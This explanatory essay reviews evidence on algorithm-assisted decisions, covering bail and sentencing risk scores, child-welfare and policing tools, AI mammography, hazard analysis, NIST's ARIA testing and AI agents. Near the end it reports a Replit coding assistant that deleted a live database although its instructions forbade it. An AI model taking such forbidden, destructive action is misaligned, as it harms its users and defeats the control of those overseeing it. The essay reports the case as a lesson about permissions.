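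Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the person can go home before trial and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score meant to inform this decision, uses age and eight or so facts about the person's criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge mainly chooses between a *signature bond*, which is a promise to return, and cash bail, which the person must pay to get out.

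*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courts. Clerks calculated the scores in every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases, and the researchers followed each person for 12 months. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

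| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily explain all of these differences, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Based on these counts, the tool could have lowered the share of people who committed a new crime by almost 5 percentage points or raised it by about 3.

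The totals also don't show a change in who was given cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in both groups. Where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the tool and 11% with it. Overall agreement between the judge and the tool rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. So the tool influenced the judge, but the two shifts almost cancelled out in the total.

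It is harder to tell whether the decisions got better, because nobody can observe how people who had to pay bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of this problem, because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of those people in one group, fewer of them in that group must face unnecessary bail. In the first year's counts, people who received a signature bond and committed no new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the tool and 53.1% with it, which implies that the tool reduced unnecessary bail by 0.7 percentage points. People who received a signature bond and committed a new crime made up 22.4% of cases without the tool and 21.3% with it. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed the method,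 found no significant change in the judge's errors.

The judge may have been right not to follow the tool more closely. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and following it every time would have led to considerably more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts. Whether the judge did better overall depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against outcomes such as missed court dates. For missed court dates, the analysis clearly favours the judge over the tool only if one unnecessary bail order counts as at least 1.6 times as bad as one missed date.

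The trial is therefore weak evidence that officials waste accurate predictions. It shows that a tool with some predictive power can change decisions without improving them. Because it compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, it cannot show what effect a more accurate tool would have had. Both analyses cover only about 40% of the cases in the full trial. Without waiting for the remaining results, Dane County planned to print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody starting in January 2020, according to a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019).

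### Selective overrides

Judges follow a tool's advice for some kinds of defendant more than for others, so their departures from it do not simply weaken its effect. Virginia introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores. Yet the state's incarceration and crime rates did not change, as Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) note in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*.

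Judges departed from the risk-assessment tool's scores partly because it rated young people as high-risk, while judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy. They gave many young defendants lighter sentences than their scores suggested. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score, although Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed the overall racial gap in sentencing. They estimate that if judges had always followed the tool's advice to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, sentences would have been shorter and reoffending slightly higher. That estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

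A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without payment the default for people at low or moderate risk. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges can therefore treat groups unequally even when the tool gives the same recommendation for both, and this can happen even if release rates rise for everyone. Suppose judges used to release 50 of every 100 low-risk defendants in each of two groups, and with the tool they release 80 in one group and 60 in the other. Both groups are better off than before, but their release rates now differ by 20 percentage points.

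Differences between counties also contributed to the gap in Kentucky. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports Albright's finding that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. This may partly explain why her results differ from those of an earlier study of the same law, Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), which found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional trends. Stevenson also found that the law increased releases only slightly and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

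For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges and several other court officials about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania adopted in 2020 to score risk. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some knew little about it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". After years of public criticism, the state had cut back what judges could see. If a person's risk was high or low, the screen showed only the words "Additional Information", to suggest that the judge might order a background report. Some counties ordered these reports routinely and others rarely did, whatever the tool advised. A more accurate score would have had no effect on judges who never saw it. Only 17% of the judges Pruss contacted agreed to talk, but the state's own early analysis also found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

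Officials can also ignore scores they do see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at a selective American university that showed its admissions staff a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two similarly accurate models, which gave different scores to 73% of 19,545 applicants, and chose at random which model's score staff saw. Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission from about 4.0% to 4.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate does not rule out an increase of about one percentage point, which would be large relative to a 4% admission rate. If staff do give the score little weight, arbitrary differences between models would have little effect on applicants, but so would a more accurate model.

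Courts seem to rely too little on software, whereas reviewers of face matches and recruiters in experiments often trusted it too much. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk scores in criminal justice, concludes that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review found frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the scores too heavily. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found fewer incarcerations and slightly less reoffending where courts used such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

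These results fall far short of those in simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases. If judges had followed the model, crime before trial could have fallen by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or the number of people in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Most scores that courts use are simpler than this model, so the gap between simulation and practice comes from weaker tools as well as from judges overriding them.

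Many of these tools predict whether police will arrest someone again, which depends partly on where police look, so a score that predicts arrests accurately may still misjudge who will commit a crime. Zilka and colleagues compared four risk scores for Black and white people in Texas. Among people of the same age and sex with similar arrest records, the scores were 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher for Black people. When the researchers used surveys to add an estimate of crimes that had not led to arrest, the gap rose to between 4.5 and 11 points. A judge who discounts such a score may be correcting an error that the score's test results do not show.

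### When staff are right to disagree

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to check whether staff can tell when a risk score is wrong. In August 2016, the county's child welfare hotline introduced a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 using records of the family's contact with public services. Call workers decide whether to investigate, but if the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will later be removed from home, it marks an investigation as mandatory, and only a supervisor can approve skipping it. For more than a year, the fault gave the tool some incorrect inputs, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low.

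De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the correct scores. Workers investigated 66% of all calls marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. Among the calls they investigated in that range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led the agency to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the others.

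The workers took some account of the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but different ones. For calls that the correct score would have marked for mandatory investigation, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%. The share of investigations that led to services or involved a family with an open case rose from 37% to 44%. This is a before-and-after comparison, and it measures what the agency did, not whether children were safer.

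"Wrong" here means that a score differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so the study does not show that workers could spot mistakes in the model itself. The workers could also look up the correct records and had learned the job without a score. New staff who have only worked with the tool may be less able to notice a fault. Still, if the county had automatically investigated every marked call, it would have investigated families over every false alarm the fault caused. Lee and colleagues cite another study of the same hotline, which found that workers' judgement reduced the gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children from 20% to 9%.

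Whether discretion helps depends on what information the official has that the model lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges, some of whom made better bail decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The better judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. Forcing every judge to follow the algorithm would prevent the worse judges' mistakes but discard the useful information the better judges have.

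### When the available action does not help

Officials can also follow a good prediction and achieve little. In 2012, Wisconsin launched a statewide system that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that schools can help them in time. It was meant to reduce deep racial disparities in achievement and help more underserved students graduate (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, 2025).

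*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of the state's use of an early warning system. The system accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. To test whether this helped pupils, the researchers compared those whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoffs between risk labels. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

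In the same study, the researchers question whether schools needed individual predictions. In Wisconsin, the risk of dropping out depends heavily on the school and district. They argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' surroundings. If so, a more accurate individual score would add little, because the state could already find the places where many pupils need help. Providing useful help there, such as better teaching or more counsellors, is harder than finding the pupils.

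In 2013 Chicago police used arrest records to compile the Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people they considered most likely to be involved in gun violence. They sent the names to local commanders with little guidance on what to do. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Being on the list made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, and the programme did not reduce the city's homicide rate. People on the list were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

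Three of the 405 people killed in Chicago over about a year were on the list. About 0.7% of the people on the list were killed, compared with 0.015% of the city's roughly 2.7 million residents, so they were nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as the average resident. But even if police had protected everyone on the list perfectly, they would have prevented only three of the 405 deaths. A better model might have put more future victims on the list, but without an effective way to protect them, it would mainly have given the police more people to watch. The study matched people on the list with similar people who were not on it, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

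Gunshot detection systems report possible gunfire rather than forecast it. Microphones across a district pick up loud bangs, software estimates where they came from, and police go there, often when nobody has called them. In 2021 Chicago's inspector general reported that officers found evidence of a gun crime after about 9% of alerts. The other alerts were not necessarily false alarms, because someone can fire a gun and leave no trace. But residents care less about whether an alert was correct than about whether fewer people get shot.

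Doucette and colleagues (2021) studied 68 large metropolitan counties between 1999 and 2016 and found that ShotSpotter, the most widely used gunshot detection system, had no significant effect on gun homicides. The microphones often cover only small parts of a county, which could hide a local benefit. Piza and colleagues examined the covered areas more closely in Kansas City and Chicago. Police recovered more ballistic evidence or guns, but the researchers found no reduction in the number of people shot. The extra evidence could still help solve crimes, and a faster response might save an injured person whom nobody had reported.

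Gunshot alerts also slow the police response to people who call for help. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares compared Chicago police districts before and after they received the detection system. Afterward, dispatchers took about a minute longer to send officers to urgent emergency calls, and officers arrived about two minutes later, probably because officers investigating an alert cannot answer another call. A more accurate detector could shorten these delays if it raised fewer false alarms, or lengthen them if it picked up more real gunfire and gave officers more alerts to answer.

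### Better predictions or more help

An agency that has an action that works must still decide whether to spend its next dollar on finding the right people or on helping more of them. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a *prediction-access ratio*:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a small expansion of access / gain from a small improvement in prediction

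Access means the share of the population that the programme can serve. If the ratio is 5, a small increase in access does five times as much good as an equally small improvement in prediction. In the simplest case, the benefit of the programme varies from person to person along a bell curve, and the agency serves the people with the highest predicted benefit. The ratio is then

γ / α

where α is the share of people the programme can serve and γ is the square root of the share of variation in benefit that the predictor explains. If the predictor explains 9% of the variation, γ is 0.3, which is also the correlation between predicted and actual benefit.

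Suppose a school district can tutor 2% of its pupils and has a predictor with γ = 0.30. The ratio of γ to the share of pupils tutored is 0.30 / 0.02, or 15, so tutoring one more pupil in every hundred would do about 15 times as much good as raising γ from 0.30 to 0.31. Because tutoring helps most pupils to some degree, reaching more of them does more good than choosing slightly better who gets the existing places.

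The agency must also consider costs. It should expand access if

ratio × (cost of improving prediction / cost of expanding access) > 1

If the extra tutoring costs $1 million and the better predictor costs $100,000, the result is 15 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the district should pay for tutoring. If the better predictor costs $50,000, the result is 0.75, so the district should improve the predictor first.

Better prediction is therefore the wiser investment when it is cheap, for instance because the agency already holds useful data it has never analysed. It is also wiser when expansion is very expensive or the programme already reaches many people. If the district could tutor 30% of its pupils, the ratio would be 1, and the cheaper improvement would be the better choice. A very poor predictor also lowers the ratio, because even a small gain in accuracy then directs much more help to the right people.

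This last point does not always hold if the benefit is all or nothing, such as whether someone finds a job. For that case Perdomo derives a different formula,

√(1 − γ²) / α^(1 / (1 − γ²))

where γ² is the share of variation explained in an underlying score that determines the outcome. With the same numbers as before, the ratio is about 70 instead of 15, which favours access even more strongly. If few people can get help, access can remain the better investment however little the predictor explains.

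All of this assumes that the action helps most people who receive it, that the agency knows the action's costs, and that the statistical model is right. The first assumption does not hold for bail and most policing, where "expanding access" would mean jailing or watching more people. It also does not hold for programmes like Chicago's, since lengthening or improving the list has no value if the response to it does not work.

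### Finding the people who are worst off

Some programmes aim to reach the people in greatest need, who are not necessarily the ones who would benefit most. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied how well an agency can find the people in greatest need. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off 20% of a population and can interview 20% of the population, starting with those a model predicts are worst off. The share of the worst-off it finds depends on *R*², the share of variation in people's circumstances that the model explains. The table applies the paper's formula for normally distributed outcomes to three cases.

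| *R*² now | Worst-off people found now | If *R*² rises by 0.20 | If the agency interviews 40% instead of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 41% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 54% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 74% | 100% | 96% |

In the middle row, doubling the number of interviews finds 25 percentage points more of the worst-off people, while the better model finds 10 points more. In the other two rows, the better model finds slightly more than doubling the interviews does. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Prediction matters most when the agency has almost no information, or when the model is nearly perfect and the agency can interview about as many people as it wants to find. If the agency can interview far fewer people than are in need, adding interviews helps much more, because even a perfect ranking would leave most of those people out.

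The researchers say most systems in use explain about 20% of the variation, which puts them near the middle row. They found the same pattern in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers, where the aim was to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment. For larger changes, the advantage of interviewing more people was even greater. Costs can reverse the ranking here too, since doubling the number of interviews means paying for many more caseworkers. The calculation also leaves out any harm from unnecessary interviews, and it measures how many people an agency finds rather than how many then get a job.

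## How the outcomes of a whole system are measured

A model that finds more jobseekers at risk is useful only if more of them end up in work. To find out, researchers have to compare what happens to people while the whole system is in use with what would have happened to similar people without it. There are several ways to do this, and each can miss some kinds of harm.

### Randomising cases or decision-makers

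In the Wisconsin bail trial, an odd or even case number determined whether the judge saw a printout with the risk score, so the two groups of defendants differed only by chance. But the same judge decided both groups' cases. If the judge had learned from the printouts which facts predict a missed court date, that knowledge would also have affected decisions in the cases without a printout, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

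Randomising the decision-makers avoids this problem but requires more cases. Outcomes under one caseworker tend to be alike, so 100 cases from one person contain less information than 100 cases from 100 people. If each caseworker handles *m* cases, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between caseworkers, then

effective number of cases = total cases / [1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ]

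If 40 caseworkers handle 100 cases each and ρ is 0.05, the trial's 4,000 cases are only as informative as about 670 independent cases.

Random assignment can also mislead when people compete for the same places. If the number of vacancies in the Philippine recruitment experiment was fixed, some of the extra offers to applicants interviewed by the AI would otherwise have gone to the other group. Using the AI for everyone would then add fewer offers, or none. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to randomise whole offices or towns.

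Neither of these trials gave one group the old version of the component and the other group the more accurate one, so they can't show what the more accurate version adds.

### When nobody can randomise individual cases

An agency that wants every office to have a tool can still measure its effect by introducing it office by office, in random order, and comparing the offices that have it with those still waiting. Suppose wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 80 a month in offices with the tool and from 100 to 90 in the others. The tool then accounts for about 10 of the 20 fewer refusals, since refusals also fell by 10 in the offices without it. If managers choose the order, the most eager offices may go first, and those might have improved anyway. The comparison also ends once every office has the tool, so it can miss harms that take years to develop, such as new staff never learning to notice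 a faulty score.

When a system acts on everyone above a threshold, researchers can measure the effect of that action by comparing people just above the threshold with people just below it, as the studies of Facebook's comment deletions and Wisconsin's dropout warnings did. The result holds only near the threshold, and it doesn't measure the effect of a more accurate score. The method fails if somebody can choose which side a case falls on. At the European bank where loan officers re-entered applications until they passed, the applicants just above the threshold would include those whose officers had tried hardest, so they would not be comparable with those just below.

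To test for unequal treatment, researchers can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a detail such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. Only the pairs that get different answers show which group does better. Suppose employers treat both applicants alike in 900 of 1,000 pairs, invite only the white applicant to interview in 60, and invite only the Black applicant in 40. If race made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, so even 1,000 pairs can leave the answer in doubt. Invented applicants also cannot start a job, so this method tests only one step in hiring and cannot measure who ends up employed. It is hard to use on credit scores because an invented person has no borrowing history.

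### Counting incidents

A count of incidents means little without the number of uses, and nobody knows how many face searches American police have run. Both numbers are known for London's live face recognition, which produced 10 false alerts in about 3.3 million scans. With so few alerts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5.5 per million. Even if a system has caused no harm in *n* independent uses, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 uses without an incident, for example, a rate of one in 1,000 remains possible.

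Incident counts rise when reporting improves, even if the system has not become more dangerous. They also cannot show how many people the previous method would have harmed.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In the face-matching experiments, an accurate matcher improved the volunteers' final answers much less than it could have. A Swedish trial of breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each breast X-ray, or to screening supported by AI. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read an X-ray and helped them spot signs of cancer.

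The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening does not detect but doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

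So screening with AI detected more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' workload. Several features of the system probably helped. Before any radiologist had formed an opinion about an X-ray, the software's score affected how many of them would read it, so part of its effect did not depend on whether radiologists trusted it. The readers were specialists, unlike the face-matching volunteers, although the passport officers' results show that daily practice alone does not guarantee good performance. A suspicious X-ray also led to further tests and, if necessary, treatment, whereas Chicago's police had no effective way to protect the people on their list. The trial cannot show which of these features mattered, because it compared the whole system with standard screening.

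Detecting a cancer also does not necessarily benefit the patient. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and the rates in the table imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. About 82 interval cancers followed in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Screening with AI therefore detected about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer were found afterwards. Chance may explain part of this gap. Some of the extra cancers may also have been slow-growing ones that would have caused symptoms only after the study ended, or never. Early detection may help women whose cancers would eventually have caused symptoms, but it leads to unnecessary treatment for women whose cancers never would have.

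The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

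### The cost of studying rare harms

Even a trial with over 50,000 women in each group can be too small when the outcome is rare. If the harm rate is *p*<sub>1</sub> in one group and *p*<sub>2</sub> in the other, the number of cases each group needs is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

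The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, which is the chance that it detects a difference of this size if there is one.

| Fall in the harm rate | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | About 200 |
| From 2 to 1 per 1,000 | About 23,500 |
| From 2 to 1.8 per 1,000 | About 740,000 |
| From 2 to 1 per 100,000 | About 2.4 million |

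For the trial in the second row, the expected number of harms is 47 in one group and about 24 in the other. By the same formula, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to confirm a difference in interval cancers as small as the one in Sweden.

Researchers who compare an old component with a new one can follow fewer people if they track only the cases on which the two disagree. Suppose the new component would cut the harm rate from 2 to 1 per 1,000, but the two versions give different results in only 5% of cases. If the harm rate in those cases is 3% with the old version and 1% with the new one, about 770 of them handled with each version would be enough. An agency would have to run both versions on some 31,000 cases to find them, but would then follow only about 1,500 people. This method assumes that the new version changes nothing in the other 95% of cases, which would be false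 if staff stopped checking the software's results after hearing that it had improved.

### Hazard analysis

Some harms are too rare to measure in a trial or too serious to wait for, so engineers try to work out in advance how they could happen. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which builds on Leveson's view that safety depends on how parts interact. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the method into four steps. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies these steps to three AI systems, including a Dutch tool that would warn clinicians when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A simplified version of that case, with some invented details, shows how the method works.

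The analyst begins with the *losses* that the people involved want to prevent, which here are a baby's death or injury and clinicians' lost time. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, such as "a baby with sepsis goes untreated". "The software misses a case" is not a hazard, because it describes a fault in one part, and an analyst who starts there may overlook other ways for a baby to go untreated. The analyst then reverses the hazard to get the requirement that every baby with sepsis must receive treatment in time.

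Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Hospital managers set the alert's threshold and the rules for responding to it, the alert prompts the clinician, and the clinician tests and treats the baby. Information should travel the other way, from the baby's test results to the clinician and from the clinician's experience to the managers and developers. Rismani and colleagues note that when a hospital requires physicians to use the alert, the software in effect controls part of the treatment, even if everyone calls it an adviser.

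The third step is to look for unsafe actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the decision to give antibiotics, they are:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The clinician dismisses an alert about a baby with sepsis |
| Somebody takes a harmful action | The clinician treats a healthy baby because of a false alarm |
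| The timing is wrong | Treatment starts only once the baby is visibly ill |
| The action lasts too long or not long enough | Treatment ends before the infection has cleared |

Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might occur. Suppose the clinician dismissed the alert because most earlier ones had been false alarms. If the hospital records how many alerts the software issues, but not which ones clinicians dismiss or what happens to those babies, its managers cannot discover the problem. Linking every dismissed alert to the baby's later diagnosis would provide the missing feedback. More accurate software would raise fewer false alarms, but it would not create that record.

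STPA lists ways harm could occur but does not estimate how often it will. The list also depends on the analyst's knowledge and imagination. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, one researcher carried out all three analyses and checked the hazards against published work and experts' views, but nobody tested whether the method reduced harm. Rismani and colleagues also point out that an analysis can go out of date, because retraining, updates or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than its safeguards change. The standard method does not usually consider this problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses it by requiring that safeguards always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

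### Three layers of evaluation

STPA helps evaluators decide what to look for, but they also need to choose where to measure it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation for systems that generate text, images or sound. The *capability* layer covers the system and its technical parts, the *human interaction* layer covers effects on the people who use it, and the *systemic impact* layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, evaluators would test how often a chatbot makes false statements, whether users believe them, and whether public trust in shared sources of information declines.

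Some harms appear only at the level of the whole system. For example, researchers can identify an applicant whom every employer rejects only by combining the employers' decisions, as in a failure matrix. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind surveyed the AI evaluations available by October 2023 and found that most of them tested capabilities, while few examined users or wider effects. They acknowledged that their survey might be incomplete.

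### NIST's ARIA programme

In 2024, NIST, whose face recognition tests measure components, announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme to study what happens when people use AI. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* (GovCIO Media & Research) that a single number is often not enough to describe a system's performance. ARIA has three levels of testing. In model testing, evaluators give an application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for a realistic task.

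Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The three tasks stood in for more serious risks. An application that had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, for example, represented systems that must protect private or dangerous information. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

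| Application's task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Scores can be compared within a row but not between rows. The travel application seemed almost free of risk in model testing but did worse with real users, while the meal planner did worst in model testing. A fixed set of prompts can therefore make an application look safer or more dangerous than it is in use. But the evidence is limited, because model testing used only three to eight prompts per task and the three levels combined different questions.

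Annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken a rule. They made 964 risk assessments of 508 conversations. They found a broken rule in 185 assessments, found none in 445 and were undecided in 111. In the other 223, they did not reach that question. These figures include conversations in which testers were trying to cause failures, so they do not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

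Even ARIA's field tests did not measure outcomes. People said in the questionnaire how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but they were not asked whether anyone with an allergy had eaten it and fallen ill. The pilot therefore covered the first two of Weidinger's layers but not the third.

The programme has moved slowly. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025, but in June 2026 NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page still listed only resources from the pilot and a 2024 workshop. A NIST (2026) presentation in March listed ARIA as a current project. In November the agency requested comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift usually means how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, so uplift studies at least include the user.

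### What component tests do better

NIST still tests components. In July 2026 it launched a programme that tests models on data kept secret from their developers, so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. The first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Every model faces the same data and scoring, so a difference between two scores comes from the models and not from the staff or customers of whoever uses them.

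Such tests are also quick enough to repeat after every update, whereas trials can take years. Gommers and colleagues enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and published their results in 2026. A hospital that wants to use newer software has to judge whether those results still apply. It can test both versions on the same X-rays. If the newer one does at least as well, the benefit will probably carry over, provided that radiologists respond to it in the same way.

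A component test can find a problem before it hurts anyone. The National Physical Laboratory needed only about 7,400 searches to show that British police software gave far more false matches for Black women than for white women at some thresholds. Known wrongful arrests are so rare that discovering this disparity from arrests alone could have taken many years. The test also located the fault precisely enough for police to reduce it by raising the threshold.

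Component tests and trials with real users are most useful together. A poor component score can save the cost of a trial, and a good one can justify starting one. During the trial, evaluators can measure the component's errors on real cases, the share of those errors that staff act on, and the final outcome. If the outcome does not improve, evaluators can use the other two measurements to look for the reason. If the component makes as many errors as before on real cases, the benchmark cases were probably easier. If it makes fewer errors but staff act on a larger share of them, the agency should change how staff check the results. If staff act on fewer errors in total but people are no better off, either the errors were not the main cause of the harm or the help that follows a correct prediction does not work.

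## Evaluating deployed AI agents as whole systems

An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Unlike a face matcher, which only returns a list of names, an agent can send an email or delete a file before anyone has looked at its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. A better model might have followed the instructions, but denying the assistant permission to delete the database would have prevented the damage however good or bad the model was.

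An employer that uses an agent to shortlist job applicants has to make similar choices about every part of the system.

| Part | In a shortlisting agent | How it can cause harm even if the model is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads applications and chooses the next step | – |
| Instructions | "Find ten people with two years' experience" | The requirement excludes people who could do the job |
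| Tools | Applicant database, email, web search | A search finds a page about someone with the same name |
| Permissions | May recommend rejections, or may send them | Rejections go out before anyone can correct them |
| Memory | Notes on past applicants and recruiters' preferences | An old mistake about an applicant affects the next application |
| Human approver | A recruiter who accepts or changes the list | The recruiter approves it without reading |
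| Other agents | Agents that book interviews or apply on people's behalf | Each of two agents assumes that the other has checked a licence |
| Outsiders | Applicants, referees, former employers | Nobody tells them about an error or asks for their side |

Replacing the model with a more accurate one changes only the first row.

### The dispute over model safety

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and that page isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To avoid helping with phishing, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor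 therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce things that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They want developers to keep testing models, and they want testers to look for new abilities that attackers could exploit. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer has little reason to look for a misuse it cannot prevent.

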